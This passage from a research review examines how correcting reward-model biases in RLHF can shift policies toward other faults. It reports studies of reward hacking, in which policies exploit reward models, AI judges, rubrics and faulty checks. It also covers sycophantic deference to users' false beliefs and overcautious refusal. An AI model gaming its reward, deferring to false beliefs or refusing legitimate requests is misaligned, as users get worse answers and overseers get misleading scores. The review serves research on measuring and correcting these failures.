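The proof keeps the audit set, both versions of the reward and the true quality fixed, and changes only the reference policy. Let each answer have a length, a level of confidence and a quality. (The proof uses unnamed features; the labels make it easier to follow.) The original reward is the sum of all three, and the corrected reward leaves length out. Under each reference policy, every feature follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and confidence and quality are uncorrelated. In the exact solution, rewarding one feature also moves any feature correlated with it. Removing the reward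 for length therefore changes average confidence by −1/β times the correlation between length and confidence, and changes average quality by −1/β times the correlation between length and quality. With β = 1:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful fix |
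| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Over-correction |

Removing the reward for length improves quality if the reference policy's longer answers tend to be worse. If they tend to be better, the reward was raising quality by accident, so removing it lowers quality. The audit set contains no information about which is true of a given reference policy, so each audit score is the same in all four rows.

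The published proof uses a correlation of +0.5 between length and confidence, whereas the table uses −0.5, so confidence falls in the proof. Lamparth and colleagues count any shift in an unwanted style, in either direction, as redirection. This definition is broad, because many people would welcome a fall in unwarranted confidence. With the sign reversed, as in the table, confidence rises, which is more worrying, and the argument still holds.

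The theorem shows that audit scores can't certify a fix in every case, though they may still be right most of the time. It also depends on the audit set differing from the reference policy's own answers. If developers sample the audit set from the reference policy and know β, they can reweight the answers by exp(r/β) and estimate what the trained policy will do. Lamparth and colleagues warn that this estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers the reference policy rarely produces. In the example of the invented details, reweighting a sample with no bad answers would not reveal the problem.

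### Testing a trained policy instead

Lamparth and colleagues' second theorem is that measuring the trained policies does separate the outcomes. The developers need the change in true quality and the change in each unwanted style between the policy trained on the original reward and the one trained on the corrected reward. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because those changes are what define the outcomes. Its use is in specifying what developers have to measure, which leads to a practical test:

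1. Choose at least two reference policies from different model lineages.
2. Optimise each one briefly against the original reward and against the corrected one, with best-of-N or a short run of reinforcement learning.
3. Measure length, expressed confidence and deference in the resulting answers, and judge their correctness by a standard independent of the reward model.
4. Report the spread of the reward scores before and after the correction, since a change of scale acts like a change in β.

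Developers who have a new reward model but no correction to test can compare each trained policy with the same policy before training. This takes more compute than running a benchmark but far less than a full training run. Few researchers do anything similar. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for reducing reward-model biases and found none with enough reported results to show that one bias had been removed without another replacing it. The studies of twelve methods measured an improvement in the policy's answers, but they didn't measure what happened to the other styles.

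The test can only detect changes in styles that somebody has decided to measure. OpenAI's evaluations before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o looked good, but none measured deference. Nobody would have thought to count the word "galactic" before Baldo and colleagues' story-writing policy began putting it into almost everything it wrote. Measuring more styles helps, but it also produces false alarms. If no style has changed, 20 independent measures tested at the usual 5% threshold still have a 64% chance of showing at least one change.

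Averages can also hide changes. A policy that became more confident when wrong and less confident when right could have the same mean confidence as before, so developers should check how well confidence tracks correctness too. This check is unreliable if the judge of correctness shares the reward model's preferences, because the judge will approve of answers that exploit those preferences.

A brief run may also end before problems appear. In the counselling experiment, the quality of the replies rose before it fell, so a test that stopped during the rise would have missed the decline. Best-of-N optimises even less against the reward model, since choosing among 16 answers moves the output at most 1.8 units of KL divergence from the reference policy. It would also have favoured the Llama-based reward model that barely improved the policy under PPO, so developers who plan to use reinforcement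 learning need to include at least a short reinforcement learning run in their tests.

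## Does removing a bias from the reward remove the behaviour?

Researchers have tried harder to remove length bias than any other style bias. Answers tend to get longer under RLHF, and because length is easy to measure and penalise, length bias should be one of the easiest to correct.

### How length came to dominate the reward

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of comparisons: human judgements of long answers to questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical questions (Stack) and machine-made dialogue pairs (RLCD). Answers grew longer on all three, from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT. To separate out the gain in reward that came from writing longer answers, the researchers compared rewards before and after training among answers of similar length. On WebGPT only 2% of the gain remained, compared with 27% on RLCD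 and 53% on Stack.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for a policy trained on the learned reward. On the other two datasets, the length formula did slightly better than the learned reward. AI judges made these comparisons and may favour long answers. Such a preference can't fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced even longer text on WebGPT but won only 48% of the time. Training for length seems to have changed the content of the answers too.

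Evaluators' preferences explain only part of this. In the WebGPT data, evaluators mildly preferred longer answers, choosing them in 55.7% of comparisons. But among answers to the same prompt, the reward model's scores had a 0.72 correlation with length, so length accounted for about half of their variation. The reward model correctly predicted only 61.5% of the evaluators' choices, and its most confident predictions followed length even when they were wrong. It had apparently learned little beyond length, the easiest pattern in the data. This supports the view that comparisons fail to separate style from substance, and specifically that the reward model is worse than the evaluators at recognising substance.

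### Balancing, penalties, separate scores and calibration

If the length bias comes from the data, balancing the data should reduce it. Singhal and colleagues discarded comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often at every difference in length. This worked very well on Stack, where the policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model and beat the ordinary PPO policy 57% of the time. On WebGPT the correlation with length disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, and the policy did worse than before. Tie training and counterfactual comparisons, described earlier, also change the data, but they add pairs instead of discarding them.

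A simpler method is to penalize length, but in the same study this made training fail on two of the datasets. On the third, it shortened answers from 94 to 72 tokens, but they lost to answers from ordinary PPO 56% of the time.

*ODIN* (2024) splits the reward model's output into a quality score and a length score. The two scores together must predict the evaluators' choices, and an extra term in the training loss pushes them apart:

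|corr(quality score, length)| − corr(length score, length)

Minimising this term pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's correlation with length towards one. Developers then discard the length score and train the policy on the quality score. At the same answer length, policies trained this way scored better than those trained with a plain length penalty.

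*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) corrects the reward model's scores without changing the model. For each answer, the method fits a line of reward against length using answers of similar length, then subtracts the reward that the line predicts. The corrected score is how much better the answer scored than others about as long.

All of these methods risk no longer rewarding good qualities that need a longer answer, such as a complete explanation. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yuyan Bu and colleagues in which both data balancing and separate scores more than doubled the reward model's failures on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. Bu's group did better by keeping the length score and varying its weight with the prompt.

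More recent methods can control length without an obvious loss. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning doubled the length of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a method that rescales the reward, the length stayed at 1,178 tokens while the model's score on a chat benchmark rose from 77.2 to 92.8. The method controlled length well, but answer length and a chat score don't show whether the model also came to express more confidence or become more deferential.

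### Biases that remain in strong reward models

*One Bias After Another* tested four recent reward models and an older one. The older model favoured long answers. The recent ones, whose developers had tried to prevent this bias, tended to err the other way by preferring concise wrong answers.

All five reward models also penalised doubt, as described earlier, and rewarded deference. The researchers chose questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. With the suggestion added, the reward models preferred the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases. They also showed two less familiar biases. An option's position in a list affected its score, and rewards were weakly correlated with how typical a text was of particular model families. The correlation averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Reward models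 may therefore prefer the prose of the models that wrote their training data, as the view that styles come from reused outputs would suggest.

The paper's remedy works on the reward model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes from an answer before producing a score:

1. Collect answers that differ in the unwanted feature, such as long and short answers to the same prompts.
2. Record the final-layer activations for each answer, and subtract the average for the short answers from the average for the long ones. The result is a direction, v, that roughly represents length.
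3. For every new answer, measure how far its activations, h, extend along v, and subtract that part.
4. Compute the score from what is left.

The third step replaces h with h − α(h · v)v, where v is a unit vector and α is the strength of the correction. An α of 1 removes the direction entirely. If the score is a weighted sum of the activations, w · h, the correction lowers it by α(h · v)(w · v). This penalty grows with how strongly the answer shows the feature and how much the reward model relied on it. If the reward model had learned to give longer answers lower scores, w · v would be negative and the correction would raise the scores of long answers.

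Removing the length direction from the older reward model cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07. For one of the recent models that penalised length too much, the correlation rose slightly, as intended. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than a point.

The effect of the correction for doubt depended on the model and on how much of the direction was removed. In one Qwen-based model, removing it completely raised the correlation between the confidence the reward model favoured and the correctness of the answer from 0.18 to 0.39. In a Llama-based model, complete removal lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing half of the direction left it unchanged. Stated confidence carries some information about correctness, and the Llama-based model had apparently been using that information well before the correction.

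The method did not fix deference. Every strength of correction that reduced agreement with users' wrong answers also reduced agreement with their right ones or caused other damage. This would be expected if, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest, reward models learn to favour agreement because users are often right. The reward model would then represent "agrees with the user" and "is correct" in nearly the same direction. The result does not rule out a real preference for agreement among evaluators, but it does show that a developer who wanted to remove that preference could not do so this way. The paper also classes the bias towards familiar model styles as resistant to simple corrections.

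### Two corrections under best-of-N

Lamparth and colleagues re-tested post-hoc calibration and direction removal on the same five reward models. For each prompt, a small Llama model wrote 64 answers and the reward model picked one. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, calibration seemed to remove nearly all of the length bias, cutting the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04.

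That figure pools answers to all the prompts, whereas best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt. Suppose requests for essays get 500-word answers that score about 2, and factual questions get 50-word answers that score about 1, but length makes no difference to the score among answers to any one prompt. Across all the answers, reward rises by 1 point per 450 words. Subtracting this trend removes the pooled correlation but introduces a bias against length among answers to the same prompt, so a 600-word essay now scores 0.22 less than an equally good 500-word one.

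The table gives correlations within prompts. The win rates, adjusted for length, compare the answers the corrected reward picks with those the original reward picks, so 50% means no change.

| Reward model | Correlation, original | Correlation, direction removed | Correlation, calibrated | Win rate, direction removed | Win rate, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | +0.168 | +0.005 | +0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
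| Allen AI, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | +0.134 | +0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | +0.065 | +0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | +0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

After calibration, all four recent reward models favoured shorter answers to the same prompt, and in three of them this bias was stronger than their original length bias, whichever direction that had been. On mathematics problems, all five models favoured longer answers after calibration. Direction removal did better, improving the chosen answers for four of the five models.

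But neither correlation predicts quality well. The smallest Skywork model ended up with the strongest bias against length, but its choices still improved slightly. Direction removal made the Allen AI model almost neutral about length, but its choices got worse. Its original preference for shorter answers may have been useful, in which case removing it was an over-correction.

*One Bias After Another* may understate how well calibration works. Max Lamparth and Daniel Fein co-wrote the paper, so they were comparing their own method with a rival. The paper tested calibration only at its default strength, although calibration's developers had reported better benchmark results with a stronger setting. In the original tests, calibrated rewards improved the length-adjusted win rate of policies trained with DPO by about 7 to 9.5 percentage points.

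### A length penalty in a full training run

Lamparth and colleagues tested what a correction does to a trained policy by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama chat model against the 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model built on Llama. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores several answers to each prompt and reinforces those above the group's average. The penalty subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, and they ran each setting four times, for 600 steps per run.

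They then tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions without answer choices. For TriviaQA, the policy also had to state the probability that its answer was right. The deference test measured how often the policy gave up a correct answer when the user questioned it.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
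|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Without a penalty, training did not change confidence or accuracy. With the stronger penalty, answers got shorter, but the policy's stated confidence rose and its accuracy fell. Stated confidence also predicted correctness less well. The chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Deference showed no clear change.

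Lamparth and colleagues class this as harmful bias substitution. They attribute it to the extra words that hedging takes. Language models tend to write more when they are uncertain, so penalising length discourages expressions of doubt, which the reward model already scored lower.

To see how this could happen, suppose (with invented numbers) that the reward model takes 0.3 points off a hedged answer for its wording and adds 0.3 for its extra length. The two cancel, so training doesn't change how often the model hedges. If a penalty removes the reward for length, only the deduction for wording remains, and at β = 0.1 the exact solution divides the odds of a hedge by about 20. The actual reward model did favour longer answers to the same prompt, so a similar cancellation may be why ordinary training left confidence unchanged.

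The explanation is plausible but incomplete. On TriviaQA the policy stated its confidence as a number, and a high number takes as many words as a low one. The penalty could have raised these numbers only indirectly, if learning to drop hedges led the policy to express more confidence in general. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the policy had come to rely more on expressing confidence to earn reward.

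The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and about four-fifths of that increase came from lower accuracy. Dropping a hedge does not make a correct answer wrong, so the loss of hedging cannot by itself explain this drop. The unchanged MMLU score suggests that the policy hadn't lost much knowledge, but the experiment does not show why it used that knowledge less well. The size of the drop is also uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the final accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

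The stronger penalty went well beyond removing a bias. Ordinary training had added only 12 tokens to the average answer, perhaps partly because the researchers capped answers at 256 tokens during training. A penalty of 4 more than reversed that growth, and its effects on confidence and accuracy were too small to distinguish clearly from chance. The clear harm appeared at a penalty of 8, which made answers 22 tokens shorter than before training. A developer who wanted only to stop answers from growing would have chosen the weaker penalty.

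Even with these reservations, the experiment is the best direct evidence that fixing one stylistic fault can worsen another. It fits the view that strong optimisation exploits errors in any learned reward. So does the earlier counselling experiment, where new habits replaced the ones a retrained reward model had learned to penalise. But the reward model's bias against expressions of doubt was a known fault, and better comparison data might have removed it before training. The experiment also used only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, so it can't show that there will always be another fault to exploit.

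### Where else the pressure could go

A length penalty does not always push a policy towards confidence. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Miao and colleagues trained three models with a similar penalty. Answer quality still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was overcautious refusal. The study gave examples of these refusals but did not compare their frequency with that of a policy trained without the penalty. If the finding holds, the same correction can make one model overconfident and another overcautious, depending on the reward model and on which short answers the policy already tends to write.

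Deference is another candidate. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to Cheng and colleagues' collection of Reddit posts in which users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the poster's conduct were 124.5 characters shorter than those that did not, after adjusting for differences between models and between posts. Approval can be brief because it doesn't need the explanation that a correction usually does. However, the researchers found no reliable link between length and each model's separate verdict on who was at fault.

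At roughly four characters per token, 124.5 characters is about 30 tokens, so a penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens would take about 2.5 points off the critical answer. This suggests that a length penalty could make advice more deferential. The training experiment found no such effect, but it tested whether the policy abandoned facts under pressure, not whether it approved of people's conduct. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models were more deferential than the originals and also wrote shorter answers (734 characters against 877). All of this evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show that shortening answers causes deference.

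Published studies give little evidence of how common such side effects are. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on correcting reward biases and found none that could rule out substitution. In five of them, answer quality fell in at least one setting. That count includes two methods that Lamparth and colleagues re-tested and two cases of data balancing. In the fifth, a length penalty added to DPO lowered the win rate for summaries from about 56% to 45%. Another thirteen papers did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's answers, and none of the 30 measured the resulting policy's confidence. Harmful substitution could therefore have gone unnoticed in these studies.

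### The smallest penalty on agreement

A developer who wants to limit side effects could look for the correction that changes the policy least. Shapira and colleagues derive such a correction for deference. It aims only to stop reinforcement learning from making the policy agree with false beliefs more often than the reference policy does.

Take a prompt that contains a false belief. As before, p is the share of the reference policy's answers with the feature, here agreement, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) among agreeing and correcting answers. Subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer multiplies m₁ by exp(−λ/β), so the odds of agreement after training become:

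[p / (1 − p)] · (m₁ / m₀) · exp(−λ/β)

These odds exceed the original p/(1 − p) only if (m₁/m₀) · exp(−λ/β) is greater than 1. The smallest sufficient penalty is therefore:

λ = max(0, β · log(m₁ / m₀))

This penalty also gives the policy closest, in KL divergence, to the one that uncorrected training would have produced. One part of the divergence comes from the split between agreeing and correcting answers, and the other comes from the mixture of answers within each group. A uniform penalty doesn't change the mixtures, so the second part is zero. The first part grows as the share of agreeing answers moves away from its uncorrected level, so the closest policy returns that share to p and moves it no further.

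If every agreeing answer scores 0.41 higher than every correcting one, the right penalty is 0.41 whatever β is. When scores vary, the right penalty depends on how strongly the developer optimises. Suppose 30% of the reference policy's answers agree with the user. Of these, 90% score 0 and the other 10%, which are unusually persuasive, score 1. All corrections score 0.2.

| β | Agreement after training without a penalty | Smallest sufficient penalty |
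|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 32% | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 0.57 |

Agreeing answers have the lower mean reward, so a developer who looked only at means would see no need for a penalty. At β = 0.1, that would be a serious mistake. The correct penalty brings agreement back to 30% but doesn't restore the original answers. Almost all the remaining agreement comes from the persuasive tenth, so the model would endorse false beliefs as often as before, but more convincingly.

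The penalty only prevents deference from increasing, so it does not lower the rates that the policy had before reinforcement learning, such as the high rates that Yang and colleagues measured after supervised fine-tuning.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the results might not carry over to new prompts. So Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that keeps agreement from rising on average across all prompts that contain false beliefs. Agreement can still increase on some of these prompts if it falls on others.

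The weak point is the detector, the program that must recognise during training when an answer agrees with the user. The penalty should apply only when the user is wrong, so something must also check whether the user is right. For the detector, Shapira and colleagues suggest an AI judge, a small trained classifier or a direction in the model's activations. They warn that users often imply their beliefs instead of stating them, and that a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its mistakes.

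Even a small error rate in the detector matters under strong optimisation. In the earlier case, agreement always scores 0.41 higher and starts at 30%. If the detector misses one agreeing answer in ten, a penalty of 0.41 removes the advantage only from the other nine. Agreement then rises to just 31% at β = 1, but to 75% at β = 0.1, with most of it in forms that the detector does not recognise. If the detector missed only one in a hundred, agreement would still reach 41% at β = 0.1.

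A 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman gives some practical support for penalising agreement. They measured sycophancy from the reward model's activations and subtracted it from the reward score. With one reward model, best-of-N sampling had selected more sycophantic feedback on poems as N grew, and the penalty reversed that trend. With another, sycophancy was already falling as N grew, and the penalty made it fall further. They tested only up to N = 32, which leaves little chance of selecting feedback that benefits from the detector's mistakes, and they did not measure the quality of the selected feedback. Shapira and colleagues have not yet tested their own penalty in training.

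## Do AI judges, rubrics and checkable rewards avoid the problem?

If models learn their styles from what people like, developers could try taking people out of the evaluation. An AI judge doesn't get tired and has no conduct of its own for a model to flatter. A rubric covers specific points instead of overall appeal, and a program that checks a sum doesn't measure tone. On this reasoning, deference and unearned confidence should fade once people stop choosing which responses to reward.

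The view that strong optimisation exploits any imperfect score predicts a much smaller benefit from replacing human raters. The formula for the trained policy includes the reward but not its source, so a gap in reward has the same effect whether it came from a tired rater, an AI judge or a faulty test. Replacing people should therefore change which styles the policy learns, but it should still learn some styles because they raise the score.

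### Judges that follow written principles

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) was an early attempt to replace some human comparisons. The researchers kept 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, but used a language model to label another 182,831 for harmlessness. Each harmlessness prompt contained a conversation, two replies and one of 16 written principles, chosen at random. The model's probabilities for the options "A" and "B" became the label. Training then continued as in ordinary RLHF.

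The new policy was almost never evasive, whereas earlier models had often answered sensitive questions with a stock refusal. But Anthropic had asked the workers who labelled the earlier models' training data only to pick the more harmless reply, and a refusal is harmless. Giving those workers better instructions might also have reduced evasiveness.

With too much training, the policy began to respond too harshly, or to tell users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

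The strength of the labels also mattered. When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, and policies trained on them gave more extreme responses. The researchers therefore limited the labels to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 99% label corresponds to a reward gap of 4.6, and a 60% label to a gap of 0.41. An overconfident judge therefore has much the same effect as a smaller β.

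### What AI judges like

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of answers that differed in only one feature. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with emojis 86.75% and the one with a list 75.75%. Several open preference models also favoured bold text and lists.

The study used ordinary comparisons to measure people's preferences. In Chatbot Arena, 7.6% of winning answers and 4.5% of losing ones contained bold text. In a benchmark judged by GPT-4, 42.8% of winning answers and 16.8% of losing ones did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 favours length, bold text and lists, as people do but usually more strongly, and that it also favours emojis and links, which people don't. The comparison is rough because these answers also differed in content and came from different models.

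*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared people and AI judges on the same set of only 30 pairs. Two people preferred the version formatted with markdown (simple markup for headings, bold text and lists) 57% of the time on average, while four of five AI judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The table shows results from larger sets of pairs with equivalent content. Each score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the formatted or longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the other.

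| Judge | Markdown over plain text | Longer over shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

A policy trained on Llama's choices would probably learn to pad its answers, unlike one trained on Claude's. All of these judges are at least a year old.

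Newer models still give hedged writing lower scores than confident writing. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 504 conference papers in a more confident style and a more hedged one, with instructions not to change the content. Six AI reviewers scored each version separately. Depending on the reviewer, the confident version got the higher score 1.3 to 7.0 times as often as the hedged one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest ratio, would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the hedged version.

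In a follow-up with three of the reviewers, adding hedges to the confident papers lowered scores from all three, while removing emphatic words had a smaller effect. This matches what Zhou and colleagues found in human comparisons. Still, the hedged papers had about nine times as many hedges as the originals, and the added hedges may have weakened some of the papers' claims. The study also measured only scores, not what a policy trained on them would learn.

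Judges may also favour prose from their own model family, but the evidence is mixed. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared each family's win rate under its own judge with its win rate under other judges. The rate was 3.8 percentage points higher for Gemma's family under the Gemma judge and 2.6 points higher for Llama's under the Llama judge, but 2.8 points lower for Qwen's under the Qwen judge.

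*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why AI judges differ. The study asked 21 judges to compare answers overall and on 87 separate qualities. Even when two judges picked different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the comparisons of single qualities. They differed in how much weight they gave each quality. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave empathy more weight than correctness. Naming the criteria in a rubric did not directly set these weights. Agreement was much lower on factual accuracy, at 64.2%. This matters because a reward model tends to rely on style when its labels carry little information about correctness.

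### A hundred biased comparisons

A judge's odd preference can bias a reward model even if it affects few labels. Zhang and colleagues took comparisons scored by GPT-4 and removed every example that contained a list. A reward model trained on the rest chose lists 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the version with a list always won. The reward model chose lists 71.5% of the time when these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, or at most about 100 pairs, and 77.5% of the time when they made up 0.7%. Policies trained with similarly biased reward models used more bold text and lists, especially when they kept generating new answers for the reward model to score.

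Such a small number of pairs was probably enough because nothing else in the data concerned lists. In a dataset where a third of the answers contain lists, a hundred pairs would have less effect because thousands of others would also involve lists. The result is therefore most worrying for rare features, such as an unusual word or a stock reassurance.

The GPT-4 labels in this dataset showed weaker format preferences than GPT-4's overall verdicts did elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-4 scored named qualities, such as truthfulness, one at a time. Rubrics extend this practice of scoring qualities separately.

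### Why a list of things to include rewards length

In rubric-based training, an AI judge checks whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions in this way. To find the judge's mistakes, they took the criteria it had newly marked as met and calculated the share that three stronger models all rejected. During medical training, this share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B.

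But the better judge solved only part of the problem. With the rubric, the three stronger models preferred the trained policy's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to the rubrics' criteria. Criteria that required something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria that required the judge to verify a claim or required something to be absent. As training went on, answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more wrong ones.

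An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, nine for things to include and one for making no false claims. An extra paragraph has a 20% chance of meeting another of the nine, which adds 0.02 to the expected score, and a 10% chance of introducing the first error, which subtracts 0.01. The expected score rises overall, so the policy learns to add the paragraph. If the criterion on false claims carried half the total weight, the same paragraph would add about 0.01 and subtract 0.05.

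Mahmoud and colleagues' evidence for this mechanism is correlational, and they ran each setting once. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests the incentive more directly by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A policy can therefore omit the key recommendation and still increase its reward by naming a few extra items.

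After training, the policy's score on rubrics like those used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", it wrote almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case. Cutting answers by 42% did not restore the score, so length was more a symptom than the cause. Grouping the same criteria, so that an answer earned credit only if it met all those in a group, recovered a third of the loss. The paper's full method, which also cancels a group's credit for specified failures, raised the score to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

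Rubrics worked better elsewhere. Two AI judges that saw no rubric preferred the untrained model in at most 1.4% of comparisons in creative and other writing. In dialogue, one judge preferred it in 24% of comparisons and the other in 45%. Some of that success may come from style, since AI judges tend to favour certain styles.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes regularly grading the policy with a stronger judge from another model family, to show when the policy is catering to the judge used in training. This should catch errors specific to the training judge, but not a preference for markdown that judges from several companies share.

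### Rewards that a program can check

A program that checks only whether an answer is right gives hedged and unhedged versions of the same answer the same reward. Training can still make unhedged answers more common if they are right more often. But when right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the factor m₁/m₀ can't exceed unhedged answers' accuracy divided by hedged answers' accuracy. If 59.8% of unhedged answers and 36.0% of hedged answers to a prompt are right, as the error rates in *Wrong with Confidence* would imply, training multiplies the odds of an unhedged answer by at most 1.7, however small β is, compared with 58 for a 60–40 preference at β = 0.1.

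However, a simple check gives no credit for answering "I don't know", so the reward favours guessing. A model that hasn't learned the capital of Vanuatu earns nothing for that answer, but it might earn the reward by naming a city.

Checks also make mistakes. Code can pass the available tests and fail on other inputs. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse a check that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. Let p be the share of answers it accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so that p(1 − q) of all answers are right. If p rises from 50% to 80% while q rises from 10% to 50%, the reward improves but right answers fall from 45% to 40%. In general, correctness falls while reward rises whenever:

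p · (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of change of p)

They also prove that developers cannot detect this from the training record alone, because the prompts, answers and check's verdicts it contains would look the same if every accepted answer were right. Someone has to judge a sample of accepted answers by other means. In their language-model experiment, reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on such samples reversed the decline.

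Whether an error spreads depends partly on how many prompts it is accepted on. The exact solution leaves q unchanged on each prompt because all accepted answers earn the same reward, but weights shared between prompts can shift it. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a tiny model that learned 64 multiplication problems. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. When the check accepted a given wrong answer on only one problem, the share fell to 2.5%, because training on the other problems penalised that answer. When the check accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, the share ended at 16% on average, which is not clearly different from the start. At a higher learning rate, it rose by 60 percentage points.

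The model is far too small to show what happens in practice, and the paper cites studies of larger models with conflicting results. But the paper does suggest worrying about checks that accidentally reward a style, because a model could use that style to exploit the error in almost any answer.

Checkable rewards can also train habits that conflict with later requests. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics, with a check that looked for the final answer in a box. They then asked the model to put the answer after four hash marks instead. It had done so 95% of the time before training. Training lowered that rate by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five runs and raised it by 2.5 points in the fifth. In the four runs where the rate fell, nearly every answer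 that didn't follow the requested format used the box.

Such habits can make training look more successful than it was. In another experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score rose from 11.1% to 75.4% when answers had to be in the requested format to count. When answers in other formats also counted, the gain was 4.6 points.

### Where judgement remains

Many requests have no answer that a program could check. Baldo and colleagues give counselling and creative writing as examples, and open-ended medical advice, feedback on a draft and advice about a quarrel are similar. They argue for keeping preference reward models in such cases, because a rubric covers only what its writers thought to include. Their own method adds an AI judge's penalties to the reward model's score. Rubrics can also be hard to apply, even for clinicians. In a 2026 study they cite, psychiatrists agreed poorly when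 rating models' responses with a shared rubric.

| Substitute | Removes or reduces | Keeps | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | Evasive refusals, with suitable principles | Liking for lists and bold text; dislike of doubt; liking for length in some judges | Liking for emojis and links in GPT-4; stock reassurance after too much training |
| Rubric | Probably some format bias | The judge's own mistakes | Longer answers; easy points that make up for a missed key one |
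| Checkable reward | Direct reward for tone or agreement | Habits from the starting model | Guessing; fixed answer formats; errors that the check accepts |

The evidence mostly supports the prediction that replacing people with AI judges or rubrics changes which styles a policy learns. Several human preferences remain, as expected if the judges learned from human text and human comparisons. Checkable rewards come closest to avoiding the problem because they ignore style, but a program that also scored tone could bring the problem back without any human evaluator.

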